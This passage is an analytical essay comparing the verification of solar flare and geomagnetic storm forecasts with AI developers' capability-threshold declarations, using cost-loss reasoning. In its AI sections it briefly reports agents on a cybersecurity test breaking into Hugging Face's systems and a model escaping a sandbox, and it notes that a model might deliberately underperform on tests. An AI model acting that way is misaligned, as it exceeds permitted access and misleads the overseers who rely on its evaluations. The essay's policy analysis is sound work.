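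The paper also wrongly treats NOAA's low best cut-offs as a sign of under-confidence. It assumes that a well-calibrated forecast should have its best cut-off near 50 per cent, but the cut-off that maximises such a forecast's true skill statistic is the event's base rate. Counting one more day with flare probability *p* as a yes adds, on average, *p* ÷ (number of flare days) to the hit rate and (1 − *p*) ÷ (number of quiet days) to the false positive rate. The first increase is larger than the second whenever *p* is above the base rate. M-class flares have a base rate of 20.6 per cent, and NOAA's best cut-off one day ahead was 20 per cent. X-class flares have a base rate of 2.6 per cent, and the next probability above that used by NOAA's forecasters is 5 per cent.

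The reliability diagrams are better evidence, and their results are mixed. One-day forecasts of M-class flares were well calibrated, but when forecasters gave an 80 per cent chance of a flare three days ahead, one occurred only about 60 per cent of the time. X-class forecasts above 20 per cent were too high, although there weren't many of them.

### A quiet month and an all-clear

Camporeale and Berger then tested two situations that matter to astronauts, using the 5 per cent cut-off. One is the first X-class flare after more than 30 days without any. NOAA's forecasters missed 10 of these 66 flares and raised 1,257 false alarms. The researchers find both numbers alarming, because a single missed flare could kill an astronaut outside a spacecraft, and mission planners may start ignoring the warnings after so many false alarms.

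But a forecaster who gives a 5 per cent chance of a flare expects none 19 times out of 20, so the false alarm ratio of 96 per cent is close to what accurate 5 per cent forecasts would produce. The forecasts also distinguished quite well between days with and without flares. A flare occurred on 4.3 per cent of the days to which NOAA's forecasters gave a chance of 5 per cent or more, and on 0.17 per cent of the others, a 25-fold difference. Persistence, the baseline that beat NOAA at the 50 per cent cut-off, would have missed all 66 flares, because by definition none of them followed a day with a flare.

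The other situation is the all-clear, when mission planners want to know whether astronauts can safely go outside again. The researchers looked at the three days after each X-class flare. Another X-class flare occurred in 151 cases, and NOAA's forecasters caught 150 of them. In the 614 cases without one, the forecasters put the probability below 5 per cent only 38 times. These 765 cases are slightly more than three times 254, so the researchers apparently counted some days more than once.

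That is a limitation for anyone planning a spacewalk, but it isn't an error in the probabilities. About 20 per cent of all these cases did bring another flare, so a forecaster had good reason to stay above 5 per cent. Planners need someone who can pick out the safe days, and a test at one cut-off can't measure how well NOAA's forecasters do that.

### Replies and other checks

Camporeale and Berger's study appeared in the journal *Space Weather* in October 2025, and NOAA doesn't appear to have published a reply. An older study, *Validation of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's Solar Flare Forecasting* (Crown, 2012), gives NOAA's forecasters some support. It compared more than 31,000 of their forecasts for individual sunspot regions between 1996 and 2008 with the look-up table they start from. With a probability cut-off of 25 per cent, the forecasters caught 49 per cent of X-class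 events, while the table caught 25 per cent. Their judgement evidently helped, although years of experience made almost no difference to their scores.

NOAA has also checked its own forecasts. An archived page from its Space Weather Prediction Center gives results for X-class forecasts from 1986 to 2006, and the Center's page on ROC curves lists yearly files from 1996 to 2016. The Center's *Forecast Verification* acknowledges that people need to know a forecast's limitations to use it well, but the yearly files end in 2016, so they don't help much with today's forecasts.

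"No added skill" is too harsh as a summary of this evidence. NOAA's forecasters rank dangerous days better than any of the simple rules, and their one-day M-class probabilities are sound. But a user who acts only when the probability reaches 50 per cent would do at least as well by checking whether there was a flare yesterday, and NOAA's website doesn't suggest a different cut-off. (Which cut-off to use depends on what false alarms cost, a separate question.)

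Newer methods have had the same difficulty. *SHAPE* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that forecasts flares of M-class and above. Its probabilities had a Brier skill score of 0.16 against climatology, but persistence scored slightly higher than the model on the true skill statistic. Berger is extending the checks to geomagnetic storms. *Verification of SWPC Kp, Ap, and F10.7cm Forecasts*, by Jordan and Berger, compares NOAA's forecasts of the Kp index with simple baselines.

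### Proton warnings are better, but later

NOAA's record on radiation storms looks much stronger. Bain, Steenburgh and colleagues (2021), in *A Summary of National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration Space Weather Prediction Center*, checked its warnings over two solar cycles:

| Warning | Period | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 storm (protons above 10 MeV) | 1997–2008 | 68% | 23% | 57 minutes |
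| S1 storm (protons above 10 MeV) | 2009–2019 | 91% | 24% | 88 minutes |
| Protons above 100 MeV | 1997–2008 | 43% | 20% | 31 minutes |
| Protons above 100 MeV | 2009–2019 | 53% | 38% | 10 minutes |

Forecasters issue these warnings after they have seen an eruption, or once the proton count has begun to rise, so they have far better information than someone estimating tomorrow's chance of a flare. Any warning that comes before the alert counts as a hit, even if only by one minute. There is no false positive rate, because nobody can say how many times forecasters correctly decided not to issue a warning.

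NOAA also gives daily probabilities for radiation storms, and these forecasts are more successful once a storm has started. Bain and colleagues found 119 occasions when a day without a storm was followed by a day with one. With 50 per cent as the threshold for predicting a storm, forecasts made before the first of the two days never got both days right. Forecasters tended to give probabilities above 50 per cent only after a storm had started. They were better at judging how long it would last, and in the second cycle their one-day forecasts had a Brier skill score of 0.25 against persistence.

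The reliability diagrams also showed that between 2009 and 2019, when forecasters gave a one-day probability below 40 per cent, storms occurred only a third to a half as often as forecast. Bain and colleagues attribute this bias to a preference for alerting customers over risking a miss. They mention that several experienced forecasters retired around the start of that period, and that most of their replacements came from the military, where a miss usually brings a heavier penalty than a false alarm.

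### The Met Office's accidental threshold

British forecasters had a similar tendency. Sharpe and Murray (2017), in *Verification of Space Weather Forecasts issued by the Met Office*, compared 19 months of forecasts, starting in April 2015, with a baseline of how often each grade of storm had occurred in the previous 180 days, or each class of flare in the previous 120. They found little evidence that the forecasters did better. Only the next-day storm forecasts beat the baseline with 90 per cent confidence, and only in the last of the 12-month periods tested.

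Both G1 storms and M-class flares occurred less often than forecast. For storms, the probabilities fitted better when the researchers counted days on which Kp reached only 4-minus, just short of the official threshold. For flares, the forecasters gave too high a probability for M-class and too low a one for the weaker C-class. Sharpe and Murray infer that the forecasters were unintentionally using a threshold between C-class and M-class. Comparing the forecasts with measurements exposed this discrepancy. An AI company would have no such comparison to correct testers who had drifted from the written meaning of "meaningful" help.

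Even Kp is somewhat uncertain at first. NOAA publishes an estimate straight away, and a German research centre publishes the definitive value about a month later. In the first ten months of 2016, the two differed on 81 days. Evidence about rare events also builds up slowly. Sharpe and Murray had 19 months of daily forecasts but still couldn't score those for X-class flares or for storms at G3 and above, because too few of these events had occurred.

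### Forecasts that an AI developer could score

Solar forecasters can do all this because each day they publish a probability, with a date, for a defined event. Some AI forecasts also have a probability and a date. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

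To their credit, these forecasts are bold enough to be proved wrong, but they will be hard to score. Someone has to decide what counts as "virtually all tasks". The exception for a slowdown is just as hard to apply, since it's unclear whether Anthropic's six-week training delay counts as one. There will also be only one outcome, which isn't enough to tell judgement from luck. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 65 per cent will have a Brier score of 0.12 and one who gave it 35 per cent will have 0.42. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed. The revision also makes it unclear which forecast to score. NOAA's archive keeps each day's forecast as issued, and a fair check on the AI Futures Project would likewise score every dated version.

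Anthropic's November 2026 declaration about its automated-research threshold also amounts to a forecast, because it rested on expected progress. The threshold's definition includes a baseline. According to version 3.4 of the framework, Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If the company published a probability, a date and the measure of progress it will use, outsiders could check the result later. They would still have to judge whether AI had caused the acceleration, because causation is part of the definition.

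Predictions of test results would provide a longer record. Before training a model, a developer could write down, say, a 70 per cent chance that it will complete the 32-step simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts. The result would be known within months, and the developer could make similar predictions for every model and test.

Forecasts of AI capabilities can also be compared with simple baselines. On the benchmark index that Anterola and colleagues use, extending Anthropic's earlier trend would have predicted a score of about 151 for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161. A developer that knows its own training plans should be able to make a more accurate prediction than the trend line. If it can't, its expectations are a poor basis for a safety decision, as NOAA's forecasts would be if they really did no better than persistence.

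The record of forecasts would grow slowly. Ten correct forecasts out of ten at 90 per cent confidence would not establish that a forecaster is reliable, because someone who is right only three-quarters of the time would manage the same about once in 18 tries. Twenty tests of one model also provide less evidence than twenty separate trials, because a model that turns out stronger than expected will probably do so on many of the tests at once.

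Test results are also less final than a proton count. Testers who learn better ways to bring out a model's abilities may find that a model they cleared last year could do the task all along, and a model might deliberately underperform. A developer could check for such errors by retesting old models with each new method and publishing how many of its "below the threshold" decisions held up. This would be the closest anyone could come to calculating a miss rate for capability thresholds. Even a good record would show only that the developer can predict its test results, which may be a poor guide to danger, as the S-scale is for airline passengers.

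### The buffer Anthropic could not establish

Anthropic's first framework already contained a checkable prediction, the sixfold buffer between its early-warning tests and the danger level. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, quotes the company's practical reason for wanting this margin. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a model already in use, it expected that the buffer would usually let it avoid withdrawing the model.

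A developer would check a buffer like this by noting the scale of the first model to trigger its early-warning test and then watching larger models. If a model only three times that scale turned out to be dangerous, the buffer would have failed. This resembles checking the lead time of a proton warning, except that the margin is measured in scale rather than minutes.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence and that, in one domain, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish a buffer. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

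The revised framework relied on more frequent checking. Anthropic would consider full tests whenever a model had four times the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model it had fully tested. It would also consider them after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting, which it counted in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. A sixfold buffer would have comfortably covered a fourfold gap between tests. Without that buffer, Anthropic had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after outsiders had improved it, barring surprising advances. It conceded in a footnote that estimating these future effects was "very difficult".

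That judgement is still a forecast, but it can't be given a Brier score because it has no probability attached. By July 2026 the event being forecast had also become less definite. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This is understandable when tests become too easy within months, but it seriously weakens verification, because a forecaster who defines the event after it has happened can hardly be wrong.

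### Why a year without a catastrophe proves little

Someone who predicted each January that the year would pass without an AI catastrophe would have been right every time so far, for the same reason that a forecast of "no X-class flare" is right 97.4 per cent of the time.

A year without a catastrophe provides little evidence about how likely one is. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.01 per cent. The probability of ten years without one is about 90.4 per cent on the first estimate and 99.9 per cent on the second. After ten such years, an observer who initially found the two experts equally credible would favour the second by only about 52 to 48. Even this small shift depends on the risk staying constant throughout, and AI models have changed a great deal over a single year.

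Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. If a company decides that a model is dangerous and adds filters, and no attack follows, the decision may have been a false alarm, the filters may have worked, or nobody may have tried. A NOAA watch doesn't affect the storm, so forecasters can always find out whether a G4 storm arrived. If they graded storms by damage, they would have the same problem as AI companies, because a grid operator that reconfigures its network after a warning may prevent the blackout that would have confirmed the warning. An AI developer can avoid part of the problem by predicting things that its safeguards don't change, such as how well the model performs a dangerous task with the filters switched off.

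## How many false alarms are worth accepting?

Camporeale and Berger found that treating any NOAA forecast of 5 per cent or more as a warning would have caught nearly every day with an X-class flare, but would have raised about a hundred times as many false alarms as a 50 per cent cut-off. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms and missed flares do, which varies from user to user. An airline that carries extra fuel because of a false alarm wastes some money, while a missed flare could kill an astronaut on a spacewalk.

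### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a user can protect against an event at a cost *C*, which they pay whether or not the event happens. If it happens and they haven't protected, they suffer a loss *L* that protection would have prevented. When the probability of the event is *p*:

- expected expense of protecting = C
- expected expense of not protecting = p × L

Protecting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, so the user should protect when

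p > C ÷ L

If a precaution costs $10,000 and prevents a loss of $200,000, the cut-off for acting is a 5 per cent chance of that loss. A user who acts at exactly that probability will have about 19 false alarms for every hit, and will break even by spending $200,000 on 20 precautions to prevent one $200,000 loss. At any higher probability the user comes out ahead, even though most of the warnings may still be false.

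The rule requires calibrated probabilities, because a user who trusts a 20 per cent forecast when flares follow only 10 per cent of the time will take precautions too often. *L* includes only the damage that the precaution prevents. The rule minimises average expense over many decisions, so an operator that could not survive one large loss should choose a lower cut-off.

A forecaster who says only yes or no has chosen one cut-off for everyone, and it will be wrong for many users because *C* and *L* differ between them. Kubo (2019), in *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?*, cites several earlier analyses in which a probability had more economic value than a yes-or-no forecast.

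### What the flare forecasts would have cost

For X-class flares one day ahead, the two cut-offs give roughly these counts over 9,828 days:

| | 50% cut-off | 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 20 | 236 |
| False alarms | 32 | 3,140 |
| Misses | 234 | 18 |

The counts are approximate because they are calculated from hit rates and false alarm ratios that Camporeale and Berger rounded to two decimal places.

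A user pays *C* for every hit and false alarm, and *L* for every miss. The total is 52*C* + 234*L* with the higher cut-off and 3,376*C* + 18*L* with the lower one. These are equal when 3,324*C* = 216*L*, so the lower cut-off is cheaper once the loss is more than about 15 times the cost. The number of false alarms is the least certain figure, since the published accuracy of 69 per cent implies about 3,030 rather than 3,140. The break-even point is near 15 with either number.

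The figure of 15 comes from the 3,324 days when the forecast was at least 5 per cent but below 50, the only days on which the two cut-offs lead to different decisions. A flare occurred on 216 of those days, or about one in 15, so protecting on all of them is worthwhile only if a flare does at least 15 times as much damage as a day's protection costs.

The same calculation works for other strategies. The next table gives total expense over the whole period, in multiples of the cost of one day's protection. Persistence here means protecting on the day after any X-class flare.

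| Loss ÷ cost | Never protect | NOAA, 50% cut-off | Persistence | NOAA, 5% cut-off | Always protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 508 | 520 | 656 | 3,410 | 9,830 |
| 10 | 2,540 | 2,390 | 2,260 | 3,560 | 9,830 |
| 20 | 5,080 | 4,730 | 4,270 | 3,740 | 9,830 |
| 100 | 25,400 | 23,500 | 20,400 | 5,180 | 9,830 |
| 500 | 127,000 | 117,000 | 101,000 | 12,400 | 9,830 |

A user whose loss is only twice the cost should, in theory, act when the forecast probability reaches 50 per cent. In practice they would have done very slightly better by ignoring the forecasts, because a flare followed only 39 per cent of the X-class forecasts of 50 per cent or more. Persistence does better than NOAA's forecasts when the loss is ten times the cost, but the comparison is a little unfair to NOAA because that user should act at 10 per cent, and the study doesn't give counts for that cut-off.

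The 5 per cent cut-off is the best of the five strategies when an unprotected flare would do between about 17 and 360 times as much harm as a day of protection. Above that, protecting every day is better, but a mission planner can't do that because it would mean never allowing a spacewalk. If a flare would do 1,000 times as much harm as a postponement, the planner's cut-off should be 0.1 per cent, but NOAA's one-day X-class forecasts never go below 1 per cent. No choice of cut-off can solve this problem, because the planner needs forecasts that distinguish between risks below 1 per cent.

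These ratios should use the average loss on a day with an X-class flare, not the worst-case loss. A flare blacks out radio only on the sunlit side of Earth, so an airline may have no flights in the affected area. If only one X-class day in ten would disrupt its flights, its average loss is a tenth of the cost of a disruption, so its cut-off should be ten times as high as one based on the full cost.

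### Why the best cut-off can be so low

A well-calibrated forecast has its highest true skill statistic when the cut-off equals the base rate, not near 50 per cent as Camporeale and Berger expected. Under the cost-loss rule, that cut-off suits users for whom the cost of acting on a warning, divided by the loss that acting would prevent, equals the base rate.

Let *s* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false positive rate. A user's average expense per day is

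C × [s × h + (1 − s) × f] + L × s × (1 − h)

Now consider a user for whom C ÷ L happens to equal the base rate, so that C = s × L. For this user, protecting every day costs the same as never protecting. Replacing s × L with C and rearranging gives

C × [1 − (1 − s) × (h − f)]

Since h − f is the true skill statistic, this user's expense is lowest when that statistic is highest. For X-class flares, the score therefore measures the savings of a user whose loss is about 39 times the cost of protection. For M-class flares, the ratio is about five. Users with other ratios may prefer a different cut-off or a different forecaster.

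Kubo proves that the best cut-off for a reliable forecast is the base rate, and checks this against ten flare-forecasting models. Six were fairly reliable, and their best cut-offs were within five percentage points of the base rate. The best cut-offs for the four unreliable models were between 15 and 39 points away. In one of Kubo's artificial examples, the base rate is 10 per cent but the best cut-off is 50 per cent, so the forecast must be unreliable.

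The test can rule out good calibration but can't confirm it. Another of Kubo's artificial forecasts had its best cut-off at the base rate and was still badly calibrated, so NOAA's low cut-off doesn't prove that its probabilities are well calibrated. Camporeale and Berger call NOAA's forecasts "systematically under-confident" when they discuss the cut-off, but their own reliability diagrams show overconfidence for X-class flares. They also say that logistic regression is better calibrated because its best cut-offs were "more moderate", even though its best one-day cut-off for X-class flares was 3 per cent, lower than NOAA's.

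Leka, Park and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II*, object to using these best cut-offs at all. Researchers can find them only after the flares have happened, and the best cut-offs change with the base rate, which varies within and between solar cycles. The paper therefore uses 50 per cent for every method. The objection is sound, but 50 per cent suits only users whose loss is twice their cost. A cut-off based on C ÷ L avoids both problems, because users can calculate it in advance and, if the forecasts are calibrated, need not change it when the Sun becomes more active.

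### When users stop responding

The cost-loss rule treats each warning as a separate decision, but people remember the last few warnings, and someone who has taken precautions for nothing several times may not take them again. Camporeale and Berger worry about this cry-wolf effect in flare forecasting but did not measure it.

In their review, Pechkis and colleagues found a similar problem among users of NOAA's scales, which they call "reaction fatigue". It arose because some users believed that the effects listed beside a grade would occur every time a storm reached it, not because the forecasts were bad. When a storm arrived as forecast but left their equipment unharmed, these users would remember a false alarm, even though NOAA would count the forecast as a hit. Pechkis and colleagues consider the problem particularly difficult for unlikely events that could do great damage, and recommend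 telling users how likely the effects are. They don't estimate how many users have stopped reacting.

The flare figures give a rough estimate of how much warning fatigue would cancel the benefit of a low cut-off. Suppose users follow every warning with a 50 per cent cut-off but ignore some, chosen at random, with a 5 per cent cut-off. If the loss is 100 times the cost, they are still better off with the lower cut-off as long as they follow about one warning in ten. If the loss is 20 times the cost, they have to follow slightly more than one in four. These results are reassuring for users with a lot to lose, but real fatigue is probably less random. An operator who has muted the notifications will miss a 60 per cent forecast along with all the 5 per cent ones. Forecasters can reduce this risk by making high-probability and low-probability warnings look different, as NOAA already does to some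 extent with separate watches and warnings.

Preparation can also make a correct warning look false. The G5 storm of May 2024 had minimal effects on systems in operation, which Pechkis and colleagues attribute partly to ten years of helping power companies protect their grids. A manager who noticed only that the power stayed on might decide that the grade was exaggerated and cut spending on grid protection.

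Preparation also changes the right cut-off. Once a company has permanently strengthened its grid, a warning prevents less additional damage, so *L* is smaller and *C* ÷ *L* is larger. The company can sensibly ignore some warnings that it used to act on, though to outsiders this would look like warning fatigue.

### Three AI grades declared without confirmation

AI developers have to make the same trade-off without counts of hits and misses. Three times since 2025, Anthropic or OpenAI has acted on or announced a dangerous level of capability before establishing that any of its models had reached it.

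In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. Its plans for these protections, published the previous October, included a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks and a system of tiered access that would let the company relax its safeguards for vetted partners. Tiered access reduces the harm of a false alarm, since a legitimate biologist can apply for an exemption.

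Anthropic's protocol-writing trials were too small to show whether the decision was warranted, and the results of its more extensive laboratory trial were ambiguous. The decision may have been a false alarm, but the evidence so far does not establish that it was.

The second case developed much faster. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of striking test results. It responded with stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

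The slowdown had another cause besides the announcement. Shortly before, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident, which did not involve Astra. The incident also shows what a miss can look like. OpenAI had not yet graded any model Critical. Its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in, so it apparently had suitable protection but was not using it where the agents were running.

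On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While attempting the new version, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

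An outside test supports part of this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular did not see it succeed against "fully hardened targets". One of its browser attacks worked only because the testers had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such an attack. OpenAI's experts, however, did see Astra escape from a sandbox.

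One of the two routes to the Critical grade requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes in detail successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, which is impressive but may not count as "many". The August statement that Critical could not be ruled out has held up well, but the evidence that Astra had reached it, as OpenAI stated in September, is good but incomplete.

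The third case is Anthropic's November 2026 declaration about AI-accelerated progress, which rested on what the company expected from future models. The declaration did not automatically stop anything, and it is unclear whether it led to the training delay or the 14-day wait that Anthropic made public the same month. There is little evidence yet on whether the expectation was right.

### Which were watches and which were alerts?

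If the event being warned about is a model crossing a capability threshold, OpenAI issued what NOAA would call a watch on 7 August and an alert on 1 September. Anthropic's May 2025 decision was a watch that nobody has confirmed or cancelled, and its November declaration was also a watch, despite its wording.

A solar watch is uncertain because the storm hasn't arrived, but Claude Opus 4 and Astra already had or lacked the abilities in question when the companies made their announcements. Better tests could have settled the matter immediately. It would help if developers used different words for "we have not tested this well enough to know" and "we expect this to happen", because more testing reduces the first kind of uncertainty but the second remains until the next model exists.

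Forecasters also cancel a solar storm watch if no storm arrives within a day or two, and airlines then stop carrying the extra fuel. A precautionary AI grade can last as long as the uncertainty does, so the burden of a possible false alarm keeps growing. OpenAI limited this burden by resolving its uncertainty in less than four weeks. Anthropic had still not resolved its uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 when it rewrote its framework nine months later.

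### What precaution costs an AI developer

The rule depends on the burden of acting on a warning, which is becoming easier to estimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor the company's models at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored activity. After the 7 August finding, OpenAI extended this monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads and the largest planned frontier training run were still on hold. OpenAI restarted the training run on 28 August. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

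Customers bear some of the disruption from false alarms. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A single decision to treat a model as dangerous leads to many smaller false alarms for individual users. How disruptive these are depends on how the system handles them. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the monitor for unauthorised actions may pause a task and ask the user to review it, whereas for developers using the API, the task stops.

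OpenAI has deliberately set its internal rule to favour false alarms. When the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a reasonable use of the cost-loss rule, whether or not anyone did the calculation, because losing an hour of computing does much less harm than another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

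Restricting a model's cyber abilities has a less obvious drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. If attackers have other AI tools, every unfixed flaw raises the chance of a successful attack, so a false alarm might increase the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. Airlines don't have this problem with false solar storm warnings, because carrying extra fuel doesn't make solar storms more dangerous.

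The airline also pays for both the precaution and the damage. An AI developer pays for most of the safeguards, but an attack would mainly harm other people. If the developer counts only its own losses, *L* will be too small and its cut-off too high. A calculation for society would have to include everyone's losses and the value of the legitimate work that the safeguards prevent.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attached a probability to its precautionary announcement. "Cannot rule out" presumably means that the company would act at a fairly low probability, which is easy to justify if the possible harm is very large. If safeguards cost $500 million and would prevent $50 billion in damage, the company should act at a probability of 1 per cent, even though it might be wrong 99 times out of 100. But "cannot rule out" could describe a chance of 2 per cent or 60 per cent, so outsiders can't tell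 how cautious the company is being or whether its standard has changed between models.

Different safeguards should also have different cut-offs, because each imposes a different burden and prevents a different amount of harm. Closer monitoring might be worthwhile at a probability of 1 per cent, and pausing training only at 20 per cent. Similarly, the grid operator in the STPI review alerts its staff at G4 but waits for G5 before reconfiguring the network. OpenAI's response in August was also partial, since it continued the work on Astra that met its new security requirements.

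As models improve, developers will find it harder to rule out dangerous abilities in any of them. If they act whenever they can't rule them out, they will eventually be acting every time. The last column of the flare table shows this strategy, which is best when the burden of protection is small enough. By February 2026, Anthropic had already chosen it for one precaution by promising a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A report is a small burden compared with a pause in training, so the company could write one every time.

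## Where should the top of the scale be when extremes are rarely seen?

A developer can take a mild precaution with every new model, but it has to reserve drastic ones, such as stopping development, for the top grade, which people have the least experience with. Solar forecasters have the same difficulty with their top grade, G5. It has no upper limit, and the strongest storm it would need to cover happened in 1859.

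### Two storms, one grade

Kp stops at 9 because the observatory readings it is based on stop at 9. At Niemegk in Germany, the reference station for these readings, a 9 means a disturbance of 500 nanotesla or more within three hours, so 2,000 nanotesla is also a 9. A measure that no longer rises with the thing it measures is called saturated.

The Gannon storm of May 2024 reached Kp 9. Kp records only go back to 1932, but the Carrington Event of September 1859 would surely have reached 9 too. To compare the two storms, researchers use Dst, an hourly index from low-latitude observatories that has no limit. During a storm, a ring of charged particles around Earth weakens the magnetic field near the equator, and Dst measures this drop in nanotesla. The more negative it is, the stronger the storm.

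The World Data Center for Geomagnetism in Kyoto, which calculates Dst, gives a peak of −406 for May 2024. For 1859, researchers reconstruct the index from readings that observers in Bombay took by eye. Love, Rigler and colleagues (2024) estimate a median of −964 in *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm*. One reading is so extreme that they suspect either an additional electric current overhead or a fault in the data. Without that reading, their median is −866. By this measure, the 1859 storm was a little over twice as strong as the one in 2024.

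That difference could matter a great deal to a power company. The grid organisation that gave figures to the STPI review recorded a stray current of 36 amps in May 2024 and starts to worry at 100. If the current grew in proportion to Dst, a storm like that of 1859 would produce about 80 amps. This estimate is rough, because stray currents depend on how fast the field changes locally, which Dst doesn't capture. But an operator who concluded from May 2024 that little happens at G5 would be judging the grade by a storm near the bottom of its range.

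### Ways to raise the ceiling

The easiest remedy is to change the words. NOAA's Bill Murtagh said in *Space weather scales are outdated and confusing* that "extreme", the label for G5, means different things to different users, depending on their equipment and latitude. Pechkis and colleagues list two changes that NOAA could make soon: rewording the label so that it doesn't suggest dire consequences every time, and adding a qualifier to G5, like the Met Office's "low" G5. A qualifier would leave existing procedures intact. But Kp is 9 for both low and high G5 storms, so without another measurement, forecasters would have to choose the qualifier by judgment.

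Extra grades above G5 have the same problem, so participants in the review recommended changing the index itself and suggested Hpo. *Geomagnetic Activity Index Hpo* (Yamazaki, Matzka and colleagues, 2022) introduced this index, which is designed to behave like Kp at ordinary levels of activity but to continue past 9. Hpo also comes in hourly and half-hourly versions, which would help users who complain that a three-hourly index is too slow.

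Switching would make comparisons with past storms harder, though. A storm with one violent half-hour might reach 9 on the half-hourly index but only 8 on Kp, so some past G4 storms could become G5. The review calls for keeping G1 to G4 as they are, which NOAA could probably do by using Kp for those grades and Hpo only above them. The Hpo record also begins decades after the Kp record, so NOAA would have fewer past storms for estimating how often a new top grade occurs.

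Some participants would rather keep five grades because people know them from the hurricane scale. Familiarity is an advantage, but that scale has the same flaw, since Category 5 has no upper limit.

An extra grade is useful only if someone would act differently when it was issued. The airlines in the review follow the same rules at S4 and S5, so an S6 would be no use to them. A grid operator that reconfigures its network at G5 might deliberately cut off some customers in a far stronger storm to save its transformers. That decision is much easier if the operator has tied it to a grade in a written plan beforehand. The operator would have to rely mostly on late notice, because forecasters who struggle to tell a coming G3 from a coming G4 are unlikely to tell a G5 from a G6 before the cloud reaches the spacecraft at L1.

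### The odds of a storm that no modern instrument has measured

NOAA's table also shows how often each grade occurs. For a grade that no storm has reached since 1859, forecasters would have to estimate the frequency from weaker storms.

They usually express it as a return period, *T*, the average time between storms of at least a given strength. If storms occur independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

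P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

A storm with a return period of 100 years has a 9.5 per cent chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of occurring at least once in a given decade. There is a 37 per cent chance (e^(−1)) that a whole century passes without one, so a long quiet spell is weak evidence that the danger has gone.

To find *T* for an extreme storm, researchers count the weaker ones, fit a curve that shows how quickly the numbers fall as strength increases, and extend the curve. Between 1957, when the Dst record begins, and 2024, six storms went beyond −400 nanotesla. Suppose the number of storms falls as a power of their strength:

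number beyond x = 6 × (400 ÷ x)^b

The exponent *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. The next table compares two values:

| | b = 3 | b = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected storms at or beyond −589, 1957–2024 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Return period of a storm beyond −850 | 109 years | 337 years |
| Chance of one in a decade | 8.8% | 2.9% |

One storm, in March 1989, reached −589. Both curves are consistent with that, but their estimates for a storm like that of 1859 differ by a factor of three. We can't tell from the record which curve is right, because they only separate clearly for storms stronger than any it contains.

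Published estimates differ for similar reasons. *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (Riley, 2012) fitted a power law to past storms and put the chance of one beyond −850 in the next decade at about 12 per cent, a figure that became well known. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic storm intensity statistics* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2015) used a lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of storm strength follows a bell curve, and estimated 1.13 such storms per century. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) tried both kinds of curve. *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, Serra and colleagues, 2019) gave much lower odds than the other three.

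| Estimate | Curve | Chance in a decade | 95% interval | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | Power law | 12% | | 78 years |
| Love and colleagues, 2015 | Lognormal | 11% | 4–21% | 88 years |
| Riley and Love, 2017 | Power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% | 92 years |
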